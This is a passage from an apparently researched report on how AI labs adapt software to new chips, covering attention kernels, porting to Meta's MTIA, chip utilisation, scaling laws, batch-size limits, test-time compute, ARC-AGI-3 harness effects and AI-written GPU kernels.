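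A faster attention kernel also speeds up only part of the model. In Dao's tests, FlashAttention-2 computed attention about twice as fast as the original FlashAttention, but it made training only 4% faster for a 1.3-billion-parameter model reading 2,000 tokens at a time. Training became 29% faster for a 2.7-billion-parameter model reading 8,000 tokens at a time, where attention accounts for more of the work. A lab that trains mostly on short texts could start using a new chip with a mediocre attention kernel and lose little while waiting for a better one.

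Some of this work becomes less useful when newer chips arrive. Nvidia's B300, a later chip in the same family as the B200, computes exponentials twice as fast, so there is less reason to approximate them in software. In *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026) warn that optimisations for Nvidia's Hopper chips may not carry over to their successor, Blackwell. Even chips of the same generation can need different kernels. According to *MpFA* (2026), attention kernels written for consumer Blackwell chips cannot make full use of the data-centre versions, which move data through the chip differently.

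Very small hardware differences can cause trouble. When Nourai and Bastani tried to run a large model on Nvidia workstation cards, the only suitable attention kernel in their serving software could not store conversations in 8-bit form, because it needed 102,400 bytes of fast local memory and the card had 101,376. This 1% shortfall meant they had to use 16-bit numbers, which take up twice as much main memory.

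Better tools make the next redesign easier. Compiling the forward pass took 55 seconds in version 3 and 2.5 seconds in version 4, which its developers wrote in a Python-based language. This saves a lot of time for engineers who test hundreds of variants. The developers also claim that people with a few months of GPU programming experience can now make useful additions.

### Moving to a different make of chip

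When engineers move to another manufacturer's chips, the hardware may work on different principles. *Triton for MTIA* (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta moved kernels written for GPUs to MTIA-2i, a chip it designed to run its own models.

When one group of threads on a GPU has to wait for data, a built-in scheduler switches to another. The GPU also manages its cache automatically. MTIA-2i leaves both jobs to software. Each of its 64 processing elements contains two small processors that send commands to specialised units, such as one for matrix multiplication and one for moving data. The program has to manage the local memory as a set of queues and issue commands early enough to keep all the units busy.

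Meta's engineers had created a language called KNYFE that gave programmers direct control over all this. Kernels written in it were as fast as C++ code that experts had tuned by hand, but only the most experienced engineers could cope with it. Meta dropped it for Triton, in which programmers had already written many GPU kernels. The existing Triton compiler could not produce code for MTIA-2i, so the engineers wrote a new one.

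They then ported 16 Triton kernels, ranging from simple rearrangements of data to several forms of attention:

| Result | Kernels |
|---|---|
| Ran directly, at an acceptable speed | 11 |
| Needed minor changes to how they calculated memory addresses | 2 |
| Needed a minor change because the chip handled mixed precision differently | 1 |
| Needed a redesign to run fast enough | 2 |

Some of the kernels also contained hidden errors. When a GPU kernel reads past the end of its data, it can mark the extra positions to be ignored. Some GPUs filled those positions with zeros, and programmers relied on this although the language did not guarantee it. MTIA-2i left whatever was already in memory, which produced wrong results and sometimes made kernels read from invalid addresses. The corrected kernels worked on both kinds of chip.

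Zhu and colleagues report much faster development in return for "a relatively small loss in peak performance." Their matrix-multiplication kernels consistently reached more than 80% of the hardware's limit, about the same as the hand-tuned C++ versions. But the fastest kernels used additions to Triton that work only on MTIA-2i. In one production task, a better way of dividing attention among the processing elements made it up to 80% faster, so an engineer who accepted the first working version could give up a lot of speed.

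Once the compiler existed, Meta tripled the number of model types that used Triton on the chip between the first and second quarters of 2025. The number eventually reached about 60. The compiler can also combine several operations into one kernel automatically. In one recommendation model, these kernels were 31% faster than the handwritten ones they replaced, although the whole model processed only 4% more queries per second.

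Meta had advantages that many other organisations lack. It designed the chip, so its compiler engineers could talk to the people who built it, and it could choose which models to move first. Zhu and colleagues compare Triton with other software on the same chip but do not report how fast the models ran on Nvidia's hardware, so readers cannot tell from their results whether the whole move made the models faster or slower. The field study of Huawei's Ascend chips found that a port also needs upkeep afterwards.

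### How busy AI chips are in practice

Training makes better use of a chip than answering users does, because the chip can process thousands of tokens for each number it reads from memory. When Dao trained a model with 2.7 billion parameters on eight A100s, the chips reached 26% of their peak speed with standard attention, 56% with FlashAttention and 72% with FlashAttention-2, so software alone made training 2.8 times as fast.

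These figures are for small models on a single machine. Large training runs use thousands of chips, which spend some of their time exchanging data. Dao's formula also counts every pair of tokens, as is conventional, but the program skips about half of them, so the formula overstates utilisation for long texts.

Nourai and Bastani found much lower figures for chips that answer users. They work for OpenInfer, which is developing software to fill idle time on AI chips, so they have an interest in showing a lot of idle time. They ran a model with 397 billion parameters on four workstation cards and raised the load until the system was just meeting 97% of its deadlines. The matrix units were busy about 7% of the time. For Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters, they were busy 6% to 11% of the time on eight cards, although the cards had so little spare memory that many replies were late.

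Both models use a design called mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of the model's parts, called experts. This saves arithmetic but makes the memory problem worse. Kimi K2 sends each token to 8 of its 384 experts. Even if the chip handles 256 requests at once, each expert processes only about five tokens each time the chip reads it from memory.

Waiting for memory can explain only part of the idle time. In the test with the 397-billion-parameter model, the cards used only about 26% of their memory speed on average. If memory were the only limit, that figure would be close to 100%. Some of the idle time presumably came from keeping the load low enough to meet the deadlines. The kernels were also inefficient. Nourai and Bastani report that today's kernels for generating text reach about 50% of the card's memory speed, while a simple, well-written kernel reached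 99% using only 24 of the card's 188 processor blocks.

The result also depends on what one measures. At least one kernel was running for about 94% of the time the cards spent generating a token, so an operator who checked only whether the chip was busy would think it was almost fully used. Data-centre chips have faster memory and links than these workstation cards, so their figures may differ.

If the matrix units are busy 7% of the time, they could in principle do 14 times as much work, or almost four doublings. An AI could use this apparent hardware overhang on existing chips only for work that needs a lot of arithmetic and little data from memory, and only if that work did not delay replies to users.

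Nourai and Bastani tested how much of the idle capacity they could recover while running a simulated share of Kimi K2. They used an existing Nvidia feature that reserves part of the chip for one job and leaves the rest for another. Artificial background work designed for the purpose recovered about a quarter of a GPU and slowed replies by 5%. An ordinary matrix-multiplication job recovered only 9% of a GPU for a similar slowdown. Their own research system recovered about a quarter of a GPU and slowed replies by less than 2%, but they had built it by hand for one much smaller model.

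### A rough effort ratio

None of these teams published the hours they worked, but author counts and release dates give a rough upper limit. FlashAttention-3 has six authors and came out a year after FlashAttention-2. If all six had worked on it full time for that year, the redesign would have taken 6 person-years. The H100's peak speed is 3.2 times the A100's, or about 1.7 doublings, so the upper limit is roughly 3.6 person-years per doubling.

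That is a high effort ratio for the attention kernel alone. The first version had five authors. If they also worked full time for a year, the ratio is about 70% per doubling, so redesigning the kernel took nearly as much work as creating it. For the hypothetical lab described earlier, which spent 500 person-years on its whole system, the same redesign adds only 0.7% per doubling.

But a model uses many other kernels. PyTorch, the software in which researchers write most neural networks, has almost 200 core operations and more than 540 in total. Most are simple enough for a compiler to handle. If 20 of them needed as much work as attention, the lab's effort ratio would rise to about 14%. That is probably too high, because attention is unusually difficult and because Nvidia and academic researchers give away much of the work the lab would otherwise have to do.

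Porting to another make of chip does not necessarily speed anything up, so the effort ratio applies only if the invented lab gains computing power from the port. *Triton for MTIA* has 43 authors. If each had spent a year on the project, and the port had doubled the number of chips available to the lab, the ratio would be about 9%. Most of that effort would go into the compiler, which the lab would not have to write again for the next set of kernels.

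These estimates cover the work of reaching nearly full speed. For a new chip from the same manufacturer, the first working version can take almost no work. Dao's unchanged program got 35% of the H100's peak, so a lab could have started using the chips the day they arrived and gained about 1.5x in speed. It would then have needed several person-years of specialist work, by its own engineers or someone else's, to get the remaining factor of two.

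## Whether more computing power needs new algorithms

Once a lab can keep its new chips busy, it still has to turn the extra computation into a better model. One view is that this takes no new ideas, because engineers can train a larger model of the same kind on more text and it will improve by a predictable amount. But a single training run can use only so many chips, and some evidence suggests that the most valuable algorithms help only when training is already large.

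### What ten times more computation buys

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, its data and its training computation. The best-known one comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), in which DeepMind researchers introduced a model called Chinchilla:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters, which are the values that training adjusts, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became, because text is partly unpredictable. The researchers chose all five constants to fit the results of more than 400 training runs.

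Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of DeepMind's results from a published chart and found that DeepMind's constants fitted them poorly because its fitting program had stopped too early. Those constants implied about 70 tokens of text per parameter. The corrected constants imply about 20, which matches the ratio DeepMind used to train Chinchilla.

| Constant | Original fit | Corrected fit |
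|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| a | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| b | 0.285 | 0.366 |

Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the total computation is C = 6ND. With C fixed, a larger model leaves less computation for text. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives the best split by substituting D = C/(6N) into the formula and finding the N that gives the lowest loss:

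N ∝ C^(b/(a+b)) and D ∝ C^(a/(a+b))

With the corrected constants, the exponents are 0.51 and 0.49, so a lab should increase model size and text at nearly the same rate. The part of the loss above E then shrinks in proportion to C^(−0.178).

Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text, which took about 5.9 × 10^23 operations. The corrected formula predicts a loss of 1.817 + 0.082 + 0.075 = 1.974. With ten times the computation, the best model would have about 228 billion parameters and 4.3 trillion tokens, and a loss of 1.817 + 0.054 + 0.050 = 1.921. Training can reduce only the loss above 1.817, and the tenfold increase removes about a third of it. Removing half would take about 49 times the computation. For the tenfold increase, the original constants give a reduction of 30%, and *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), which used a fit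 to a different collection of text, gives 33%.

The typical probability that the model assigns to the correct next token rises from 13.9% to 14.6%, and it could never exceed 16.2%. The formula does not predict how much this improves the model's skill at writing software or proving theorems. It also becomes less reliable far from the data. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that the reconstructed runs go up to 16 billion parameters, so the 228-billion-parameter model is 14 times as large as the largest of them.

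Using the formula takes almost no engineering, but finding the right one took hundreds of training runs. Before Chinchilla, labs followed a scaling law that favoured very large models trained on little text, such as DeepMind's Gopher. Chinchilla used about the same computation as Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and four times the text, and performed better. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the corrected rule was worth 1.75 times more computation for models as small as GPT-2 and four times more for models as large as Google's PaLM, which means that the old rule wasted a larger share of labs' computation as they got larger machines.

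Training on 20 tokens per parameter is not always the right target. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this ratio minimises only the loss for a given training budget. Developers now train smaller models on much more text because smaller models cost less per use.

### What engineers adjust at each scale

A scaling law describes training runs that went well. For a larger run to go well, engineers have to retune settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the parameters. They can automate some of this retuning. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, searched for the best learning rate at five combinations of model size and amount of text, then fitted a formula to predict it for most of their other runs.

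Other problems appear only as runs grow. The gradient, the calculated change to each parameter, can become enormous or shrink to almost nothing. Memory and bandwidth can run out. Patel and Han argue that recent work on model design was valuable mainly for removing such obstacles and making more computation usable, rather than for saving computation. Their examples include changes to normalisation (the rescaling of numbers inside the network), mixture of experts, and FlashAttention.

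If they are right, much of what the field calls model research has been adaptation effort. Their experiment could not test this, because it was too small for most of the obstacles to appear. They combined seven model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with seven collections of training text from the same years. At 10^19 operations, switching from the oldest recipe to the newest helped as much as using 3.7 times more computation, and switching from the oldest text to the newest helped as much as using 12 times more. Making both changes helped only as much as using about 15 times more, well below the 44 times that multiplying the two gains would give.

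Text is also harder to increase than chips. Training a Chinchilla-style model with ten times the computing power takes about three times as much text. In 2019, a leading public collection held about 9 billion tokens, enough for a model with 450 million parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. Later collections draw on most of the public web, which is finite, and Patel and Han say the most advanced models now use up to 100 times the Chinchilla amount of text for their size.

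If a lab runs out of new text and uses all its added computation to make the model larger, the corrected formula predicts that the first tenfold increase in computation from Chinchilla removes 29% of the removable loss instead of 34%. The next removes 18% of what is left. Getting back to 34% would take new sources of text, such as synthetic text written by AI systems, or a way to learn more from the same text. Patel and Han did not test how well synthetic text works.

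### Why extra chips shorten training less and less

Training proceeds in steps. In each step, the chips process a batch of text, calculate the gradient and change the parameters. With more chips, a lab can process a larger batch at once and get through the text in fewer steps. A larger batch also gives a more accurate gradient, but beyond the critical batch size the extra accuracy hardly helps. Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a formula for this in 2018:

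improvement per step = largest possible improvement / (1 + critical batch size / batch size)

When the batch is a tenth of the critical size, doubling it makes each step 1.83 times as useful, so twice as many chips nearly halve the training time. At the critical size, the factor is only 1.33, and at ten times the critical size it is 1.05. *LIBRA* (2026) explains that a lab that goes past the critical size can still save some steps, but it has to process more and more text to do so.

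*Critical Batch Size Revisited* (Merrill, Arora and colleagues, 2025) measured the critical batch size directly on two open models, OLMo 1B and OLMo 7B. The researchers took copies of each model saved at various points in training, trained each copy for another 2 billion tokens at several batch sizes, and looked for the largest batch that did not noticeably raise the loss. The critical size was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly and levelled off at about 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens. Earlier researchers had estimated it indirectly from how much gradients vary between examples, and their estimate was too low by several orders of magnitude.

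They then trained the smaller model again, starting with a small batch and doubling its size twice. It reached a slightly better loss in 43% fewer steps. With enough chips to keep the time per step constant, the run would finish 1.75 times as fast. The change is a short schedule for the batch size and learning rate, but someone first had to find out when doubling the batch size was safe.

The critical batch size grows with the amount of training text. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, found this in models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters, while model size made little difference. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) gives their exponent for this growth as 0.47. For the ten-times-larger Chinchilla, which needs 3.1 times the text, the critical batch is then 1.7 times as large and training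 takes 1.8 times as many steps. Each step contains 5.5 times as much arithmetic, and ten times as many chips must complete it in 55% of the time for training to finish in the same time.

How long this can continue is uncertain, partly because researchers disagree about the theory. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) argues that the mechanism behind McCandlish's formula no longer applies to current training methods. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) gives the most detailed estimate of the limits. It simulates three-month training runs on Nvidia's H100 chips, with the best possible division of the work. Engineers can divide the batch, the matrices within each layer, the sequence of layers, or the experts in a mixture-of-experts model. With any of these methods, adding chips leaves each chip less arithmetic to do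 between exchanges of data, so it spends more of its time waiting.

In the simulation, utilisation started to fall significantly once training runs reached about 2 × 10^28 operations, roughly 100 times the largest run at the time. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected labs to reach that scale in about three years. Extra chips would still help beyond that point. The researchers suggest utilisation might fall with the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips, so twice as many chips would do 1.6 to 1.7 times as much work.

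Steps that must happen one after another set a much harder limit. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that a matrix multiplication takes at least 9 microseconds, including communication, however little work each chip does. A model with 100 blocks needs at least 400 matrix multiplications in a row for each training step, which takes 3.6 milliseconds. Three months therefore leave time for about 2.2 billion steps. With 4 million tokens in each batch, that is 8.6 × 10^15 tokens, enough for a model with 4.3 × 10^14 parameters. Training it would take about 2 × 10^31 arithmetic operations, and adding chips would not make a larger training run possible in the same three months.

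The limit rises with the square of the batch size and falls with the square of the number of layers. If the largest models could use batches of 17 million tokens, as OLMo could, the limit would be about 18 times as high. Better links between chips could extend efficient training by perhaps two orders of magnitude, according to Erdil and Schneider-Joseph. After that, labs would need algorithms that work with larger batches, or models with fewer and wider layers. On the most optimistic assumption about batch sizes, utilisation would stay high up to 3 × 10^33 operations.

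All these figures are theoretical and could be wrong by one or two orders of magnitude. The simulation also ignores chip failures. Money may run out first, since a run of 10^30 operations would have cost more than a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices. Dividing up the work does not seem to require a new kind of algorithm for at least the next few doublings.

### Algorithms that pay off only at large scale

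A new method can also help much more on a large machine than on a small one. Researchers measure the benefit as the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much computation the old method needs to match the new one. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), a guest article for the research group Epoch AI, distinguishes advances that help at any scale from those that help little, or even do harm, until training uses a lot of computation.

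Josephson's team at the University of Chicago tested several algorithmic advances on a version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters. Three advances that help at any scale gave a combined gain of about 3.5x, while published estimates the team reviewed put the transformer's gain in large models at 10x to 50x. Josephson concluded that "hardware and algorithms are complements", meaning that having more of one makes the other more valuable. He also cited DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million on more powerful chips. Better algorithms made up for much of the difference in computing power, but the most effective ones were the kind that work best at scale.

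The evidence for this classification is limited. Josephson's team ran its tests at one scale and relied on earlier publications for the rest. Tom Davidson, who studies whether AI progress could accelerate, objected that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. Josephson replied that an experiment on hundreds of H100s is small only by the standards of the leading labs.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested algorithmic improvements at several scales. They first replaced modern components of a small transformer with older ones. Most of these changes made less than a twofold difference each. They then trained transformers with up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million. LSTMs, which read text one token at a time, were a leading type of language model before the transformer. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as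 much computation as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

This is close to the comparison Christiano wanted for chess. His measure of adaptation, the second figure divided by the first, is about 3.7. The transformer is the better method for both targets and is also better adapted to large computers.

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the scale they use for 2023, and estimated a total gain of 3,360x over the LSTM. Moving from the LSTM to an early transformer accounts for 352x, switching to the Chinchilla rule for 3.7x, and everything else for about 2.6x. At 10^16 operations, the total might be only 20x, so an organisation with small computers would have seen far less progress from the same discoveries.

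The large figures depend heavily on the extrapolation, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls heroic because it covers about five orders of magnitude. The gap between LSTMs and transformers could also be smaller if researchers tuned both equally thoroughly. Gundlach and colleagues did not test better training text, which was the larger source of progress in Patel and Han's results.

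They also found that a transformer with components from around 2017 improved with scale at almost the same rate as a modern one, which supports the view that the method is already known. By their figures, the computation used for notable models grew 4.1-fold a year, or about 12 doublings from 2017 to 2023. The basic design kept working throughout, although many of the changes to it made large runs more stable, a benefit that a comparison of small models would not show.

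An average effort ratio would be as misleading here as it was for Go. A lab with a transformer may need only engineering to benefit from the next tenfold increase in hardware, while a lab that still used LSTMs would have needed a research breakthrough. Nobody could have scheduled that breakthrough or estimated how many person-years it would take.

Better algorithms can also depend on more computing power. The usual model of AI progress multiplies the quality of algorithms by the amount of training computation, so doubling either one has the same effect. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme alternative, in which better algorithms increase an AI's capability only while there is enough computation to use them. A lab that had already reached that limit would gain nothing from a better algorithm until it had more chips. The truth is probably between these two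 models of progress, since some algorithmic improvements help even small AI models.

### Spending more computation on each answer

Labs can also use extra hardware without training anything, by increasing test-time compute, which is the computation a trained model uses while working on a problem. Operators often do this by changing a setting, such as how long the model may reason or how many times it may try.

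A transformer does a roughly fixed amount of arithmetic for each token. If it writes out intermediate steps before answering, it can do more arithmetic, use earlier results in later steps and correct mistakes. Each token depends on the ones before it, so additional chips may not shorten the wait, but a chip that produces tokens faster does. By contrast, the attempts in repeated sampling are independent, so operators can run them on as many chips as they have.

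If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each independent attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 40% with ten attempts and 99.4% with a hundred. Extra attempts help only if someone can recognise the correct answer, for instance by running a program or checking a proof. Otherwise the operator might choose the most common answer, which fails when the model usually makes the same mistake.

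Over a set of problems, the gains from more attempts can be roughly logarithmic. Suppose a test has equal numbers of problems that the model solves once in ten attempts, once in a hundred, once in a thousand and once in ten thousand. With ten attempts at each problem, the model solves most of the first group, with a hundred it solves most of the second, and so on. Each tenfold increase in attempts adds about 25 percentage points, or 7.5 points per doubling, until nearly all the problems are solved. Chess engines gained rating points in a similar way over the middle of their range.

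Operators can also combine the two approaches. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on a competition in abstract reasoning, describes "refinement loops" as the main theme of that year's entries. In these loops, a system proposes a solution and repeatedly revises it using feedback on how well it works. Some entrants applied the same idea to a network's parameters and got competitive results from networks with only 7 million parameters.

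When a team of AI agents all attempt the same task separately, the formula for repeated sampling applies, but when they divide a project, Amdahl's law limits the speedup. If they can share 80% of the project evenly, a hundred agents finish it at most 4.8 times as fast as one, and they take longer if they have to wait for each other's results. Software that divides the work better would raise that limit, so a larger team may require adapting the software even when each agent is an unchanged copy.

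Turning up the reasoning setting is easy only because developers have already done the research needed to train models to reason. Similarly, Go programs needed Monte Carlo tree search before they could turn extra time into better moves. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change from conventional to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in training computation, although reasoning models cost much more to run.

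### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

The software around a model can matter more than the reasoning setting. ARC-AGI-3 tests AI systems on unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. The score depends on how many actions they need compared with people. A program called a harness shows the model each state of the game and carries out the model's moves.

In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for OpenAI's new model on two harnesses. On the Standard harness, which is the same for all developers, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's earlier reasoning and compresses long conversations, using features OpenAI designed for its models.

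| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

On the Standard harness, raising the effort from low to maximum increased the score by 45 percentage points and cut the total cost by about a third, presumably because the model needed fewer moves when it thought more about each one. The best score was 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, where the model scored 96.7% even with reasoning switched off. When the model solved a game on both harnesses at the same reasoning setting, it used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time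 with the Provider Adapter.

An earlier OpenAI model shows a similar effect. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% with the two features on. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI has an interest in showing its models at their best, but ARC Prize itself ran the later tests on Astra.

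Models should be compared on the same harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the 7.8% came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. ARC Prize does not regard either of Astra's scores as proof of general intelligence, because the games are small and have fixed rules.

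These results do not give an effort ratio, because OpenAI has not published how much work it took to build the two features and train its models to use them. Switching on the existing settings may then take an engineer very little time. ARC Prize also tried a third harness that let Astra write and run its own code. For a maze game with moving guards, the model wrote one program to find routes, then others to handle combat and predict the patrols.

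## How well AI systems write code for new hardware

Specialists needed about a year to redesign one attention kernel for the H100. AI systems have also been writing kernels since 2025, and they now match or slightly beat the specialists on some of them. How much this reduces the work of adapting software to new hardware depends on how well AI systems write code for chips they know little about, and on how much of a program's running time their kernels affect.

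### The generate-test-revise loop

Kernels suit automation because a computer can check whether a kernel is correct and measure how fast it runs. Most systems repeat the same steps:

1. A language model reads a reference program, usually a few lines of PyTorch, and writes a kernel that should do the same thing.
2. A compiler translates the kernel for the chip.
3. Test software runs the kernel and the reference program on the same inputs and compares the outputs.
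4. If the outputs match, the software times both programs.
5. The model reads the error message or the timings and writes a new version.

In *GEAK*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) at the chip manufacturer AMD measured how much the repetition helps by testing their system on 184 tasks. The share of correct kernels rose from 13% after the first round to 37.5% after the fifth, but only to 44% after the twentieth. The model sometimes tried to fix the same bug round after round, so the researchers limited the number of repairs. When it reaches the limit, the model has to discard the kernel and try a different approach.

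Systems also differ in how they decide which earlier kernel to revise. Google's AlphaEvolve, which has been used on kernels that train Gemini models, stores its programs in a database. Fixed rules pick some programs that score well and some that are unusual, and a language model writes a new program based on them. Nvidia's *AVO* replaces these rules with a coding agent, a language model that can read files, run programs and choose its own next step. Nvidia compared its agent with three rule-based systems, including an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, on three tasks. Each system had about 11 hours per task on an H100. The agent's kernels were about 31% better than those of the best rule-based system, which was not the AlphaEvolve version.

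### KernelBench

Most researchers compare these systems on *KernelBench*, a set of 250 tasks that Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025) collected from PyTorch programs. The tasks have three levels of difficulty (*STARK*, 2025). Level 1 contains single operations such as matrix multiplication, Level 2 contains sequences of operations that one kernel could combine, and Level 3 contains whole neural networks.

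The score, called fast_p, is the share of tasks for which the model writes a correct kernel that runs more than p times as fast as PyTorch. If a model writes correct kernels for 60 of 100 tasks, and 25 of those kernels are faster than PyTorch, including 5 that are more than twice as fast, its fast_0 is 60%, its fast_1 is 25% and its fast_2 is 5%.

In early 2025, Ouyang and colleagues found that the best models matched PyTorch's speed on fewer than 20% of the tasks in KernelBench. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, repeated the measurement that February in *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering*, because fast kernels are a bottleneck in AI development. It discarded 43 tasks that failed its quality filters, according to Stanford Scaling Intelligence's *KernelBench v0.1*. It also added 14 tasks from recent AI models and let its agent try many versions of each kernel in parallel.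 *AI Agents Speed Up GPU Kernels 1.81x with Scaffolding*, a summary of METR's post, gives an average speed-up of 1.81x at about $20 per task. Because METR changed both the tasks and the amount of searching, the models themselves had not necessarily improved.

Stanford's researchers later made the tasks larger. One simple operation had taken 0.013 milliseconds, too short a time to tell a good kernel from a mediocre one. In the new version it takes about 7 milliseconds.

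By 2026, the best systems could beat PyTorch on nearly all tasks at the easiest level, Level 1. *Towards Automated Kernel Generation in the Era of LLMs*, a survey by Yu, Zang and colleagues (2026), lists CUDA Agent as beating PyTorch on 99% of these tasks and Kernel-Smith on 70%. But these figures depend heavily on how PyTorch is run. CUDA Agent's 99% is relative to PyTorch's default mode, called eager, which runs each operation separately. PyTorch also has a compiler that can combine operations, which often makes them faster.

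Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, compared each AI-written kernel with the fastest PyTorch version they had. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 wrote correct kernels for 91% of 56 Level 1 tasks but beat PyTorch on only 22 of the tasks (39%). The median speed-up on those 22 was 1.235x. The best open model they tested, with 32 billion parameters, wrote correct kernels for 30% of the tasks and beat PyTorch on three. Some reported gains in this field came from faulty correctness checks that accepted kernels with wrong results.

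### Training a model to write kernels

Language models are trained on little kernel code. CUDA, Nvidia's language for programming its GPUs, makes up less than 0.01% of a large public collection of code, according to Baronio and colleagues. Tehrani and colleagues contrast 96 million Python examples in one collection with about 18,000 kernel examples in another. Developers can partly make up for this shortage with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes it more likely to produce the kinds of answers that scored well. This method suits kernels because test software can score them automatically.

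Baronio and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model called Kevin. A wrong kernel scores zero, and a correct one scores:

score = 0.3 + PyTorch's time / kernel's time

They also wanted to reward failed attempts that lead to a good kernel later, so they gave each attempt its own score plus 0.4 times the next attempt's score, 0.16 times the one after that, and so on. Suppose the first kernel is wrong, the second is correct and as fast as PyTorch, and the third is correct and twice as fast. Their scores are 0, 1.3 and 2.3. The first attempt then gets 0.4 × 1.3 + 0.16 × 2.3, or about 0.89.

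The researchers tested Kevin on 100 tasks, with 16 tries at each and eight rounds per try. Training raised the share of tasks with at least one correct kernel from 56% to 82%. The average speed of the best kernels rose from 0.53 to 1.10 times that of PyTorch's eager mode, counting unsolved tasks as zero. A version trained only on single attempts also solved 82% of the tasks, but its best kernels averaged 0.85x, so learning over several rounds made the kernels faster without increasing the number of tasks solved. Picking the best of 16 tries also helped a lot, since only 46% of Kevin's tries were correct and their average speed was 0.40x.

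Tehrani and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to GPT-5, a much stronger model. They work for Makora, which develops kernel-writing software, so they have an interest in good results. With one attempt per task, training increased the share of correct kernels from 44% to 77%, but the share that beat PyTorch's compiler rose only from 15% to 22%. On average, the kernels ran at 0.81 times the compiler's speed. When Makora put the trained model inside its full agent, it solved 97% of the tasks, beat the compiler on 73% and averaged 2.12 times the compiler's speed. Most of the gain in speed appears to have come from the agent's repeated testing and revision.

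Both projects involved familiar chips. Makora used the H100, and Kevin wrote ordinary CUDA. KernelBench doesn't record how long specialists would need for its tasks, so these results cannot be converted into person-years saved.

### Chips with little public code

Models do worse on hardware for which they have seen fewer examples. Wang and colleagues tested theirs on AMD's MI250 and MI300X. These chips weren't new, but programmers have published much less code for AMD's chips than for Nvidia's. The researchers reused a set of 184 kernels from an earlier benchmark and had to fix 37 that caused errors on AMD's hardware.

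They also collected 30 kernels that AMD's specialists and others had written for its chips. When asked directly, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote none of them correctly, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got 17% right. AMD's system, which put such models through the loop, got 63% right. Its correct kernels ran at 0.92 times the speed of the specialists' versions. On the 184 converted tasks, its correct kernels were 2.59 times as fast as the originals, which suggests that many of the originals were slow on AMD's chips. The models in this test date from early 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

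In *PEAK* (Tariq, Jangda and colleagues, 2025), people chose the strategy and a model carried it out. The researchers wrote 16 plain-English instructions, such as dividing a loop into tiles, and a model applied a selection of them to a matrix-multiplication kernel in an order that suited the chip. On an Nvidia chip, the finished kernels reached 90% to 99% of the speed of Nvidia's own library. On an AMD chip, they reached 86% to 92% with 32-bit numbers but only 37% to 48% with 16-bit numbers, for which the researchers had fewer optimisation strategies. The researchers found no standard library for a Qualcomm graphics chip, but three instructions were enough to reach the chip's documented speed.

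The programming language also matters. Agarwal and colleagues had the same small open model write kernels for the same chip in CUDA and in Triton, the simpler language that Meta chose for its own chips. None of the CUDA kernels worked, while 11% of the Triton kernels did. Most of the CUDA versions failed to compile because of mistakes in the surrounding setup code, so the calculation rarely ran.

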